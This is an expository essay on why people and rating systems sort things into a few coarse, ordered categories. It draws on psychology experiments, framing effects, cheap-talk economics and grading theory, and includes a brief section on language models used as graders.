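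People do much better when they compare tones in pairs than when they identify them one at a time, and decision by sampling began from this contrast. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, credit George Miller with drawing attention to it in 1956. Poor hearing cannot explain the limit on identification, because once neighbouring tones are easy to tell apart, spacing them more widely hardly improves accuracy. In one experiment, widening the range from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz had almost no effect. People also almost never confuse the two middle items of a set when they hear only those two, but often do when they hear the whole set.

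Stewart and colleagues suggest that a listener identifies a tone by judging how far it is from the last one and adjusting the last one's number, without keeping a lasting record of how high each tone is. If she has just learned that the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, she answers 6. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people identified loudness more accurately when each tone was at most one step from the previous one than when the jumps were large. Decision by sampling applies this idea to money.

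Practice can raise the number of classes people distinguish above six. Early researchers found that 12,000 trials of practice barely helped, but Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, had 12 people practise on 30 line lengths over ten sessions. Their performance rose by about 0.8 bits, enough to increase the number of classes by around three quarters. *Memory model of information transmitted in absolute judgment* goes further and calls the fixed capacity an illusion, on the grounds that the information people transmit peaks and then declines as the set of stimuli grows.

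These experiments are more relevant to ratings than to choices. A guest who scores a hotel on its own is in much the same position as a listener who hears a single tone, so the results bear on how many points a rating scale needs. A guest choosing between two hotels can compare them directly, so the limit doesn't apply to her. The limit also doesn't imply that she values hotels in six classes, because hotels differ in many ways at once. According to *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli*, people who can identify only a handful of line lengths can identify thousands of complex things such as letters and words. When Pollack and Ficks varied six properties of a tone, with five levels of each, listeners judged each property crudely but transmitted 7.2 bits in total, equivalent to about 150 classes.

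### Fuzzy-trace theory and the 600 lives

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, holds that people store both exact figures and gist, the simple qualitative meaning of the information. In *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, Reyna and Brainerd (1991) argue that people prefer to reason with gist. Adults start with the simplest gist, such as whether an option saves some people or none. If that doesn't separate the options, they ask which saves more, and they turn to the numbers only if they still can't decide.

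The theory's main testing ground is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. An unusual disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. Half of them read about gains:

- Certain option: 200 people will be saved.
- Gamble: a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will be saved.

The others read about losses:

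- Certain option: 400 people will die.
- Gamble: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 people will die.

The two certain options are the same, and so are the two gambles. But about 75 per cent of people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as gains, and about 75 per cent chose the gamble when they were described as losses. This framing effect is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) estimates its size at about 0.6 standard deviations, which matches results from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

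Prospect theory explains the effect with amounts. Its value curve flattens as gains or losses grow, and Tversky and Kahneman later estimated that value rises with the amount to the power 0.88. Without weighting the probabilities, saving 200 people for certain has a value of about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 93, so the theory predicts that people will choose the certain option. The certain loss of 400 people has a size of about 195, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 has a size of about 186, so it predicts that people will choose the gamble.

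Fuzzy-trace theory explains the same choices without a curve. In the gain version, the certain option means "some people will be saved" and the gamble means "some people will be saved or nobody will be saved". Only the gamble might save nobody, so people avoid it. In the loss version, the certain option means "some people will die" and the gamble means "some people will die or nobody will die". Here, only the gamble might prevent all the deaths, so people take it. The exact numbers would not have helped them decide, because every option leaves 200 survivors on average.

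### Removing parts of the gamble

Reyna and Brainerd realized they could test the two explanations against each other by leaving out part of the gamble's description. In prospect theory, an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so mentioning the chance that nobody will be saved should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, omitting that chance removes the contrast between some and none, so the framing effect should disappear. If the description mentions only the zero outcome, the contrast is all that remains, and the effect should grow. Prospect theory also predicts a large effect here, so omitting the zero outcome is the critical test.

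Kühberger and Tanner ran both versions in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from Germany and the United States. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. One of the four scenarios was about a disease threatening 12 species of fish. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble.

| Description of the gamble | 2010, gains | 2010, losses | 2021, gains | 2021, losses |
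|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Zero outcome removed | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the zero outcome | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

The results of both experiments matched the predictions of fuzzy-trace theory. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in another study that set the chance of success at 25, 47 and 72 per cent.

They also tested whether people respond to amounts at all. Participants could protect the health of 10 children for certain, or take a 25 per cent chance of protecting all the children, who numbered 32, 40 or 48. The gamble therefore protected 8, 10 or 12 children on average. In the gain version with complete descriptions, 44, 49 and 50 per cent chose the gamble. In the loss version, the figures were 70, 63 and 70 per cent. Across all the versions, the differences in choices between the three totals were not statistically significant. However,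 the same people answered all three questions and may have wanted their answers to look consistent.

This is a clear case of coarse sorting producing bad choices. With 32 children, the certain option harms 22 and the gamble harms 24 on average. Yet 70 per cent of participants took the gamble when they read about harm, while only 44 per cent did when they read about protection. Somebody who likes risk could defend taking the gamble, but no attitude to risk can justify choosing differently because of the wording.

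### Rival explanations of the framing effect

The truncation experiments are strong evidence against the simplest use of prospect theory, but the contrast between some and none isn't the only possible explanation for them. One reason to doubt it is that the shortened descriptions are ambiguous. A reader told only of a 1/3 chance that all the fish will survive may assume that some would survive otherwise. Told only of a 2/3 chance that all of them will die, she may assume that some would die otherwise. These assumptions would make the shortened gamble look better in the gain version and worse in the loss version, which is how choices shifted in both experiments.

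The certain option is ambiguous as well. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain option would then be better on average than the gamble in the gain version and worse in the loss version. Under this explanation, people are reasoning about amounts, but different ones from those the experimenter intended.

According to the explicated valence account, people's choices depend on whether each option's description mentions good news, bad news or both. In one version, a description scores +1 if it mentions only the good aspect, −1 if only the bad and 0 if both. We then subtract the certain option's score from the gamble's. In the standard gain version, the certain option scores +1 and the gamble 0, so the difference is −1 and the account predicts that people will avoid the gamble. In the loss version, the certain option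 scores −1 and the gamble again scores 0, so the difference is +1 and the account predicts that people will take the gamble.

DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested these theories on 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. He combined good, bad and complete descriptions in every possible way. The table shows five of the combinations, with the difference in scores and the share of choices that went to the gamble.

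| What people read | Gains: score | Gains: chose gamble | Losses: score | Losses: chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | −1 | 23.8% | +1 | 47.5% |
| Zero outcome removed | 0 | 36.7% | 0 | 29.6% |
| Only the zero outcome | −2 | 11.3% | +2 | 82.3% |
| Both options complete | 0 | 25.0% | 0 | 34.9% |
| "400 will not be saved" or "200 will not die", with only the non-zero outcome | +2 | 62.0% | −2 | 20.7% |

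The last row shows how much people's choices depend on how the options are described. People took risks when they read about saving lives and avoided them when they read about deaths, which is the reverse of the textbook effect.

The results in the row with complete descriptions fit fuzzy-trace theory least well. When people read that 200 will be saved and 400 will not, each option has something in its favour, so the theory predicts no framing effect. Several small earlier studies had found none. But *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, an earlier study by DeKay and Dou, found a remaining effect, and DeKay confirmed it in this much larger sample, with a gap of 9.9 percentage points compared with 23.7 in the standard problem.

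DeKay could explain the remaining effect only by letting good and bad news vary in degree. He supposed that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "nobody will be saved", and estimated its score as −0.23 instead of −1. A complete description of the certain option then averages about +0.39 in the gain version, which keeps it slightly ahead of the gamble. He had not registered this explanation in advance, though it also worked well on the data from the earlier study. If he is right, people judge how good or bad a description sounds on a scale with more than two or three classes.

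The experiments give good evidence that people often simplify numbers into qualities, but weaker evidence that they do it in the order fuzzy-trace theory describes. Kühberger reports a study that compared four formal models of the framing effect. A hybrid of them fitted most participants best.

Research on who shows the framing effect offers some support for the theory. Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, found that younger children attended to differences in quantity and showed no framing effect. In a study of 86 people by Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010), in *Memory reflected in our decisions*, those with high working memory showed a pronounced effect and those with low working memory showed none. Both results suggest that people learn to use gist as they become more capable, rather than falling back on it when they can't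 handle the figures. However, Kühberger finds no consistent link between framing and styles of thinking, and little effect of skill with numbers, so I would not put much weight on a single study of 86 people.

### Words for probabilities

People also sort probabilities into ordered categories when they call something likely or unlikely. Liu and Shenoy's *A Theory of Coarse Utility* (1995) cites research by Cohen, Jaffray and Said suggesting that people seldom understand probabilities in finer categories than "very likely", "likely" and "not likely".

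Judging in words may also take less effort than judging in numbers. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (2013) reports experiments in which people judged how often several features had appeared in what they were shown. Making one judgement interfered with others, but less so when the first was given in words. The paper conjectures that the easier kind of judgement should also be more accurate, other things being equal, but that would need separate evidence.

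The paper models the meaning of such words with fuzzy sets, in which a number can belong to a category to some degree. For example, a frequency of 80 per cent might fully count as "often", 60 per cent might half count, and 30 per cent might not count at all. This avoids a sharp boundary at which 70 per cent counts as "often" and 69 per cent does not.

Fuzzy boundaries do not help when people use the same term for different categories. In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

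Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Suppose a builder describes each of five independent problems as unlikely, meaning a 20 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so at least one problem is likely. The word "unlikely" is not enough to work this out, because it could also mean a 2 per cent chance, in which case all five problems would probably be avoided.

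### Several coarse criteria or one fine one

Coarse categories could be useful even to someone who can make finer distinctions. Mandler (2018), in *Coarse, efficient decision-making*, argues that they are often the way to make many distinctions with the least effort. In his example, a person wants to rank 24 films. Comparing every pair would take 276 judgements. Instead, she could sort the films by four genres, three types of director and whether the actors are famous. If there is one film for each combination, these criteria distinguish all 24, since 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. She then has to compare only six pairs of genres, three pairs of director types and one pair of actor types, ten pairs in all.

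Criteria with only two classes are even more efficient. Suppose a tenant is choosing among 16 flats, one for each combination of four criteria: cheap or expensive, near work or far away, quiet or noisy, and with or without a garden. The flats form 120 pairs, but she needs only four judgements about classes, one for each criterion, such as that quiet is better than noisy.

Coarser criteria tend to be more efficient because they can make more distinctions without requiring more effort. If a criterion has e classes, where e is more than two, merging two of them and adding a new yes-or-no criterion raises the number of distinctions from e to 2(e − 1). With four classes, for example, the number rises from four to six. The change removes one class from the old criterion and adds one dividing line elsewhere, so it need not take more effort. Repeating the change eventually leaves only yes-or-no criteria.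 Mandler proves that these are the most efficient choice even if the effort of adding another class to a criterion shrinks towards zero, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast.

His comparison of ten judgements with 276 makes the saving look larger than it is. As he notes, a person whose preferences are transitive doesn't have to compare every pair. She can rank n options in about n log₂ n comparisons, which is 64 for the 16 flats. To use the four questions, she also has to answer them for each flat, which means checking 64 facts. Checking whether a flat has a garden takes some effort, though it may be much easier than deciding which of two flats she prefers.

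She also has to decide how much each criterion matters. If she just counts the good answers, the 16 flats receive only five different totals, and six of them tie on two. Weights of 7 for low rent, 6 for being near work, 5 for quiet and 3 for a garden would give every flat a different total, but they imply, for example, that a garden and a short journey together outweigh a low rent. The tenant makes fewer comparisons within each criterion, but she still needs some judgement of how the criteria trade off, which she cannot get from a ranking of the classes alone.

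Two-class criteria also prevent majority votes from producing inconsistent rankings. Suppose three criteria rank three flats in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the tenant has no consistent ranking. This can't happen if each criterion only divides the flats into good and bad, because the flat with more good marks then wins any vote between two flats, and the number of marks puts them all in a consistent order. Committees can therefore avoid the inconsistency that Walasek and Brown expect when ranks are combined, if they accept coarser judgements.

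Coarse criteria lead to bad choices near a boundary. If the tenant counts a rent below £1,000 as cheap, a flat at £990 without a garden beats an otherwise identical flat at £1,010 with one, by 7 points to 3, even though she might gladly have paid £20 more for the garden. Her criterion also treats rents of £1,010 and £3,000 as equal. Finer classes are worth the extra effort when one attribute matters far more than the rest, as in Mandler's example of a filmgoer who cares only about the acting. They can also be worthwhile when finding and weighting another criterion takes a lot of work.

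### Reducing a lottery to one summary

Liu and Shenoy apply coarse thinking to lotteries with many outcomes. One of their examples pays $0, $100, $200 and so on up to $900, each with a 10 per cent chance. They suggest that people summarise such a lottery in statements such as "at least $100 with a 90 per cent chance" and "at least $200 with an 80 per cent chance". A person values each summary as if it were a simple gamble between that sum and nothing, then gives the whole lottery the value of its best summary.

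If we take money and probabilities at face value, the summaries are worth $90, $160, $210, $240, $250, $240 and then less. The best is "at least $500, with a 50 per cent chance", so the coarse utility is 250. In the full theory, curves like those in prospect theory first transform both the sums and the chances, and a person values gains and losses separately before adding them. The method saves effort because only one summary determines the answer.

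The theory accounts for the usual Allais choices without any special weighting of probabilities. The utilities are the same as before: 0 for nothing, 1 for 100 million and 2 for 500 million. In the first question, the certain 100 million is worth 1 and the best summary of the risky option, "at least 100 million, with a 99 per cent chance", is worth 0.99, so the theory predicts that people will play safe. In the second, an 11 per cent chance of 100 million is worth 0.11 and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million is worth 0.20, so it predicts that they will choose the chance of 500 million.

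But using only one summary can lead to a worse choice. A coin toss for $500 or nothing also has a coarse utility of 250, so the theory ranks it equal to the ten-outcome lottery, which has the same chance of paying $500 or more and usually pays something even when it pays less than $500. If we raise the prize to $501, the theory ranks the coin toss higher, although it pays $250.50 on average and the lottery pays $450.

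The St Petersburg game leads to a similar problem. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average payout is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Each summary of the game is worth $2, because the chance of winning at least a given prize halves each time the prize doubles. The theory explains why people don't offer a fortune. At face value, however, it also makes the game no better than $2 in the hand, even though the game always pays at least that much and pays more half the time.

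Liu and Shenoy propose that people ignore most of a lottery's outcomes. They based this idea partly on informal observation, although they also cite experiments in which people talked about the chance of reaching a certain sum. Their theory is best understood as a precise account of one shortcut people might take when a lottery is too complicated to evaluate in full.

### Distorted values and noisy choices

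Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, assume a different limitation, in which random noise enters a person's decision after she has valued the options, so she sometimes picks the one she values less. They ask which value curve would earn her the most money. Without noise, the best curve is a straight line, because any distortion can only lead to mistakes, but with noise it rises steeply for small amounts and flattens for large ones.

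A simplified example shows why. Suppose options are worth between 0 and 100, and the noise in comparing two of them has a standard deviation of 5. A person who uses the true values picks 4 over 1 only 73 per cent of the time, but almost always picks 100 over 81. If she instead uses ten times the square root of each value, 1 and 4 become 10 and 20, while 81 and 100 become 90 and 100. Both differences are now 10, so she chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time in each case. If the two choices are equally common, she gains more from choosing better between the small values than she loses from occasional mistakes with the large ones.

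Small values are more common than large ones in the gambles that Juechems and colleagues consider. They draw both the prize and the chance of winning it uniformly from between 0 and 1. A gamble's average payout is the product of the two, and about 60 per cent of these products are below 0.25.

Distortion can also make a person choose the worse option even when there is no noise. A 30 per cent chance of £100 pays £30 on average, and a 75 per cent chance of £36 pays £27. Someone who takes the square root of the prizes but leaves the chances alone values the first at 3 and the second at 4.5, so she picks the second. The distortion is worthwhile only if she loses less through such errors than she would have lost through noise without it.

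Juechems and colleagues tested the theory on 200 people who chose between gambles for real money. About half always received the average payout of their chosen gamble, so they faced no risk. As predicted, their choices fitted curves that flatten for both prizes and probabilities. The others had to play the gamble, and their choices fitted prospect theory better. In prospect theory, people typically give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. To derive that pattern, the researchers had to assume that people want to avoid uncertainty as well as earn money. Under their formula, a 50 per cent chance of £10 counts for only about £1.53, although it pays £5 on average. The explanation is less impressive for risky choices because it needs this extra assumption.

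The theory gives a good reason for value curves to bend, but the curves that are best under it are smooth. If the person in the example had sorted values into four equal classes, 1 and 4 would both have been in the lowest class, and she could only have guessed between them.

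## Why rating systems use a few ordered grades

The tenant who sorts flats into cheap and expensive does it for her own use. In a rating system, one party assigns the grades and another reads them, so the number of grades may also depend on what the rater wants and what the reader can do with the grades. Credit ratings, school grades and star ratings divide these roles differently.

| System | Who rates | Who reads | Number of grades |
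|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | an agency, usually for a fee from the borrower | investors | about two dozen |
| School grades | a teacher | the student, universities, employers | about five letters, sometimes with pluses and minuses |
| Star ratings | customers | other customers | five stars |

Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor (2024) give the figure for credit ratings in *Can information imprecision be valuable?* and point out that agencies could be more precise, because a borrower's chance of default can take any value. Teachers often have a mark out of 100 before they award a letter, but a hotel guest has no such mark and picks the stars directly. The limits of human judgement might therefore explain star ratings, but agencies and teachers must have some other reason to discard detail they already have.

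### How many grades a rater can use

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness, on eleven scales. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 grades, and the other ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table shows seven of the scales.

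| Grades | Correlation of first and second ratings | Separation of satisfied and dissatisfied customers | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets people express their feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 19.2 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 16.8 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 18.6 | 82.0 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 20.8 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 20.8 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
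| 10 | 0.93 | 22.3 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 23.4 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

The separation column gives a t statistic, which is larger when a scale more clearly separates the third of people who were happiest overall from the third who were least happy. The last three columns give the participants' ratings of the scales, out of 100.

Scales with two, three or four grades did worst on both reliability and separation, but many of the differences were too small to rely on. For separation, the only significant differences were between the three-grade scale and the scales with 9 and 101 grades. Preston and Colman also compared each person's total for the five aspects with an overall score out of 100. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.89 and did not differ significantly from one another. Using totals helped the shortest scales, since five answers on a two-grade scale can produce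 six different totals.

*Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity* (Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz, 2008) recommends between four and seven grades. It reports little gain beyond seven and warns that people may make new errors if a scale offers more grades than they can tell apart. The recommended range includes the six or so classes into which listeners can reliably sort tones.

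Five stars fit this evidence reasonably well, although Preston and Colman think it favours seven grades or more. A website that depends on unpaid reviewers also needs rating to be easy, and people found the five-grade scale the easiest to use. But these limits don't apply to an agency that calculates default risks from a borrower's accounts, or to a teacher who adds up marks.

### Language models as raters

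Engineers often use language models to score other models' answers, and a model can write any number from 0 to 100 equally quickly. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scale still matters. Six models and 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items on three scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently harsher than another.

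| Scale | Reliability of the models as a group | Reliability of the people as a group | Agreement between the two groups' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.944 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.840 |

The models were no more consistent with one another on the shortest scale. They agreed best with people on that scale but worst on the middle one, so agreement did not rise steadily as the scale got shorter. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0 to 10 for open-ended questions and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, though with only 25 items per task these differences could be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about the number of grades, because raters could use fractions on every scale. They could give 3.7 out of 5, for example, so the 0 to 5 scale did not limit them to six grades.

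If a model's score measured an amount, moving from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale would change only the unit, and the scores would match after rescaling. In a study by Li and colleagues, scores for toxic language nearly matched, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.95 across three scales, but the average for open-ended questions was only 0.74. They used models from 2023 to 2025 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so current models may score more consistently.

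How harshly a model grades may matter more than the length of its scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay grading, found two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading within one family of models shifted scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale. Averaging several scores from the same model made the result more stable but no more accurate. Comparing the model's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that could be removed. A shorter scale would not have solved this problem, because graders who disagree about what counts as good will also disagree about which essays deserve a B.

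### When the rater wants to exaggerate

A rater who can tell a hundred grades apart may still be unable to make anyone believe such fine ratings. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. Economists call such reports cheap talk because they take no money or effort to make and nobody can verify them.

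Suppose an agency knows a borrower's quality, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Investors want to estimate it correctly, but the agency wants their estimate to be 0.05 too high. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the investors' estimate and the estimate that side wants.

Exact reports can't work here. If investors believed them, the agency would report 0.55 for a borrower of quality 0.50. Investors who expected this would subtract 0.05, which would give the agency a reason to add more. Broad grades can work because the agency can exaggerate only by moving a borrower up a whole grade. For most borrowers, this would raise investors' estimate more than the agency wants.

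The cut-offs must be placed so that, at each one, the agency is indifferent between the grades on either side. Investors who know only that quality lies in some interval will estimate it at the midpoint, so at a cut-off t the agency's preferred estimate, t + 0.05, must be halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one has length U, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + U/2. The point halfway between them is t + (U − L)/4, which equals t + 0.05 when U = L + 0.2. Each grade must therefore cover 0.2 more of the range than the grade below it.

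Three grades have lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4, which add up to 1 when L is about 0.13. The cut-offs are then about 0.13 and 0.47. With four grades the lengths would add up to 4L + 1.2, which is more than 1 for any positive L, so three is the maximum.

| Grades | Cut-offs | Investors' estimates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.70 | 0.023 |
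| 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |

All three rows are equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In the first row the agency's reports carry no information and investors ignore them, which is always possible in cheap talk. The names of the grades don't matter. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibria of this kind exist well beyond the uniform case. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, so the theorem stands.

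The agency does not benefit from its own bias. Its average loss with three grades is the investors' error plus 0.05², or about 0.018. If it could commit to reporting exactly, its loss would be 0.0025. *Credible ratings* (2008) describes a similar problem, in which a good rating means less when the agency cannot commit to honesty, while a bad rating means as much as before.

In the uniform case, a sender with bias b can use N grades only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Five grades require a bias below 0.025, and 24 grades require one below 0.001. If cheap talk alone explained why there are only about two dozen credit ratings, the interests of agencies and investors would have to match almost exactly, which is unlikely when agencies take fees from the firms they rate.

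The model also assumes that raters lose nothing by lying. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies raters who lose something when they depart from a private reference point, such as an internal score or a valuation model. However small that loss is, there is an equilibrium in which readers learn almost everything the rater knows, although the rater inflates the reports heavily and readers correct for it. Coarse grades are therefore a much safer prediction for a casual recommendation than for an agency that keeps internal records and may have to defend its ratings in court.

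### Why a certifier might prefer coarse grades

Goel and Thakor, in *Information reliability and welfare*, adapt cheap talk to credit ratings. In their model, the rating agency cares about both the firms that issue debt and the investors who buy it. It would like to inflate ratings a little, but it prefers an honest rating to one that is inflated too much. When there are only a few widely spaced grades, raising a rating by even one grade would inflate it too much, so the agency reports honestly. Goel and Thakor also show that competition between agencies can make ratings coarser.

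In their theory, coarse ratings are a second-best solution to the agency's temptation to lie. But Biswas and colleagues argue that coarse ratings can be useful even when the agency is honest and investors know it. Suppose there is no interest and there are no rating fees. Good and middling firms each need to borrow 100 for a project that returns 150 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Good firms always succeed. Middling firms succeed 80 per cent of the time if their managers make an effort that costs them 12, and 40 per cent of the time if they don't.

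If the agency identifies each firm exactly, lenders must ask a middling firm for 125 to break even, even if they expect its managers to make the effort. Success would then leave the firm 25, so the effort would raise its expected profit by only 0.4 × 25 = 10, too little for its managers to make it. Lenders foresee this and refuse the loan. If the agency instead gives both kinds of firm the same grade, and they are equally common, lenders can ask every firm for about 111. Success then leaves a middling firm 39, the effort is worth 0.4 × 39 = 15.6, and the managers make it. Each middling project now produces a net gain of 8 that would be lost under exact ratings.

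This raises good firms' repayment from 100 to 111, so they would prefer an agency that told them apart from the rest. Biswas and colleagues find that competing agencies provide exact ratings when precision costs nothing, even though coarse ratings would be better overall. The theory therefore explains why ratings are coarse only if finer ones cost agencies something. It also predicts more precise ratings in recessions, and Biswas and colleagues cite two studies that found this. Neither they nor Goel and Thakor explain why there are about two dozen grades rather than six or sixty.

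The two theories have different implications for regulators. If Goel and Thakor are right, a way to verify agencies' information would allow finer ratings and better investment, but if Biswas and colleagues are right, finer ratings could cut off firms that would have done well with cheaper loans. *Seller paid Ratings* (2022), which bears on the first possibility, finds that ratings can be precise when what sellers pay a rater is publicly disclosed, whereas secret payments tend to be inflated for high ratings and lead to coarse ratings.

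A certifier may also use coarse grades to attract applicants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier that only wants to inform the public but cannot test a firm without its consent. Suppose quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a firm's payoff is the public's estimate of its quality, minus 0.4 if it applies. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. A firm at exactly 0.8 gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from applying and the same from staying away, because firms without a certificate are judged at their average quality of 0.4.

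If the certifier publishes only a pass at 0.5, firms that pass have an average quality of 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. Passing is worth 0.5, more than the cost, so every firm above 0.5 applies. The public's average squared error falls from 0.043 to 0.021, because it learns something about many more firms. Giving a pass from 0.4 to 0.8 and exact scores above that reduces the error further, to 0.011. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative scheme in their model, and that the best one is always either pass-fail or a pass grade with exact scores at the top.

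They also report that of 174 voluntary environmental and similar labels in OECD countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, but the contrast is what we would expect if certifiers used coarse grades to attract applicants. Customers don't need a hotel's consent to review it, so the theory predicts that review sites will publish detailed scores, and most do. The theory is less useful for schools, where pupils can rarely refuse a grade.

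### Letter grades and effort

*Grading Exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2009) gives a reason that suits schools better. It shows that if students care mainly about their rank in class, a teacher can often make them work harder by publishing letter grades instead of exact marks.

A made-up class of two shows how this can happen. Anna scores 70 to 90 if she works, with every mark equally likely, and 60 to 70 if she doesn't. Ben scores 50 to 60 if he works and 40 to 50 if he doesn't. With exact marks, Anna always comes first, so neither can change their rank by working.

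Now suppose the teacher gives an A for 80 or more, a B for 50 to 80 and a C for anything lower. If both students work, Anna gets an A half the time and ties with Ben on a B the other half. If she stopped working, she would always tie with him, and if he stopped, he would always come second. Each now has a reason to work, provided that they care more about improving their rank than about avoiding the effort.

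The A has to be hard to get. If the teacher lowered the cut-off to 70, Anna would get an A whenever she worked, so Ben could no longer match her grade by working and would stop. Anna could then stop too, since her B would beat his C. This illustrates Dubey and Geanakoplos's result that, when abilities differ widely, the best scheme awards fewer A's than there are top students. A curve that gave one A and one B would also fail, because Anna would always get the A. Dubey and Geanakoplos prove that fixed cut-offs are better than a curve when students' scores are independent. If an exam may turn out unexpectedly hard for everyone, scores are not independent and the case for a curve is stronger.

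The argument depends on students caring about rank. A student who wants to learn the subject, or who needs a certain mark for a scholarship, may work harder if every extra mark counts. The argument also depends on exact marks staying private, because students who compare their marks out of 100 can work out the full ranking.

### How much detail a reader can use

A reader choosing among a few actions may need only a few grades. Suppose hotels' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a guest gains q − 0.6 from staying at a hotel of quality q. With no information she stays at home, because the average quality is 0.5 and booking would lose her 0.1 on average. With exact scores she books whenever quality is above 0.6, and her gain averaged over all hotels is 0.08. A rating that shows only whether quality is above 0.6 gives her the same gain, because it leads to the same bookings.

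Even a badly placed line keeps most of the value. If the line is at 0.5, hotels above it average 0.75, so she books them all and gains 0.075 per hotel. Her only mistakes are booking hotels between 0.5 and 0.6, which finer grades would help her avoid. A more precise score for a hotel at 0.9 would not change her decision.

This reasoning also suggests why credit ratings have more grades than the other two systems. Investors differ in how much risk they accept, and each needs a cut-off near their own limit. If 23 groups of investors had 23 different limits, 24 grades would serve them all. However, a lender setting an interest rate can choose from a whole range of rates, and so can use any extra precision.

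The same is true of someone comparing options rather than accepting or rejecting one. Stars don't help a guest choose among ten four-star hotels. According to Harbaugh and Rasmusen, Amazon, Yelp and TripAdvisor show exact numerical rankings as well as stars or half-stars. They also report that the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the energy costs on appliance labels with a star rating. The commission's review and its own tests showed that consumers learned most from the exact figures. This counts against the idea that coarse grades are popular because readers can't cope with numbers.

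### What coarse grades cost

A grade boundary can separate nearly identical cases, as the tenant's £1,000 limit for a cheap rent does. In the cheap-talk example, investors estimate a borrower of quality 0.46 at 0.30 and one of quality 0.47 at 0.73. Boundaries also distort effort. A student one mark below an A has a strong reason to work, but a student in the middle of a wide band may see no point in trying for two more marks.

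Measurement error makes grade boundaries less fair. Suppose exam marks have a random error with a standard deviation of 3, and each letter covers 10 marks. If students' true marks are spread evenly across the bands, about 24 per cent will get the wrong letter. Bands of 20 marks would cut this to about 12 per cent, but each wrong letter would misstate a student's performance by more. Publishing the mark with its margin of error would avoid this trade-off but would complicate the report.

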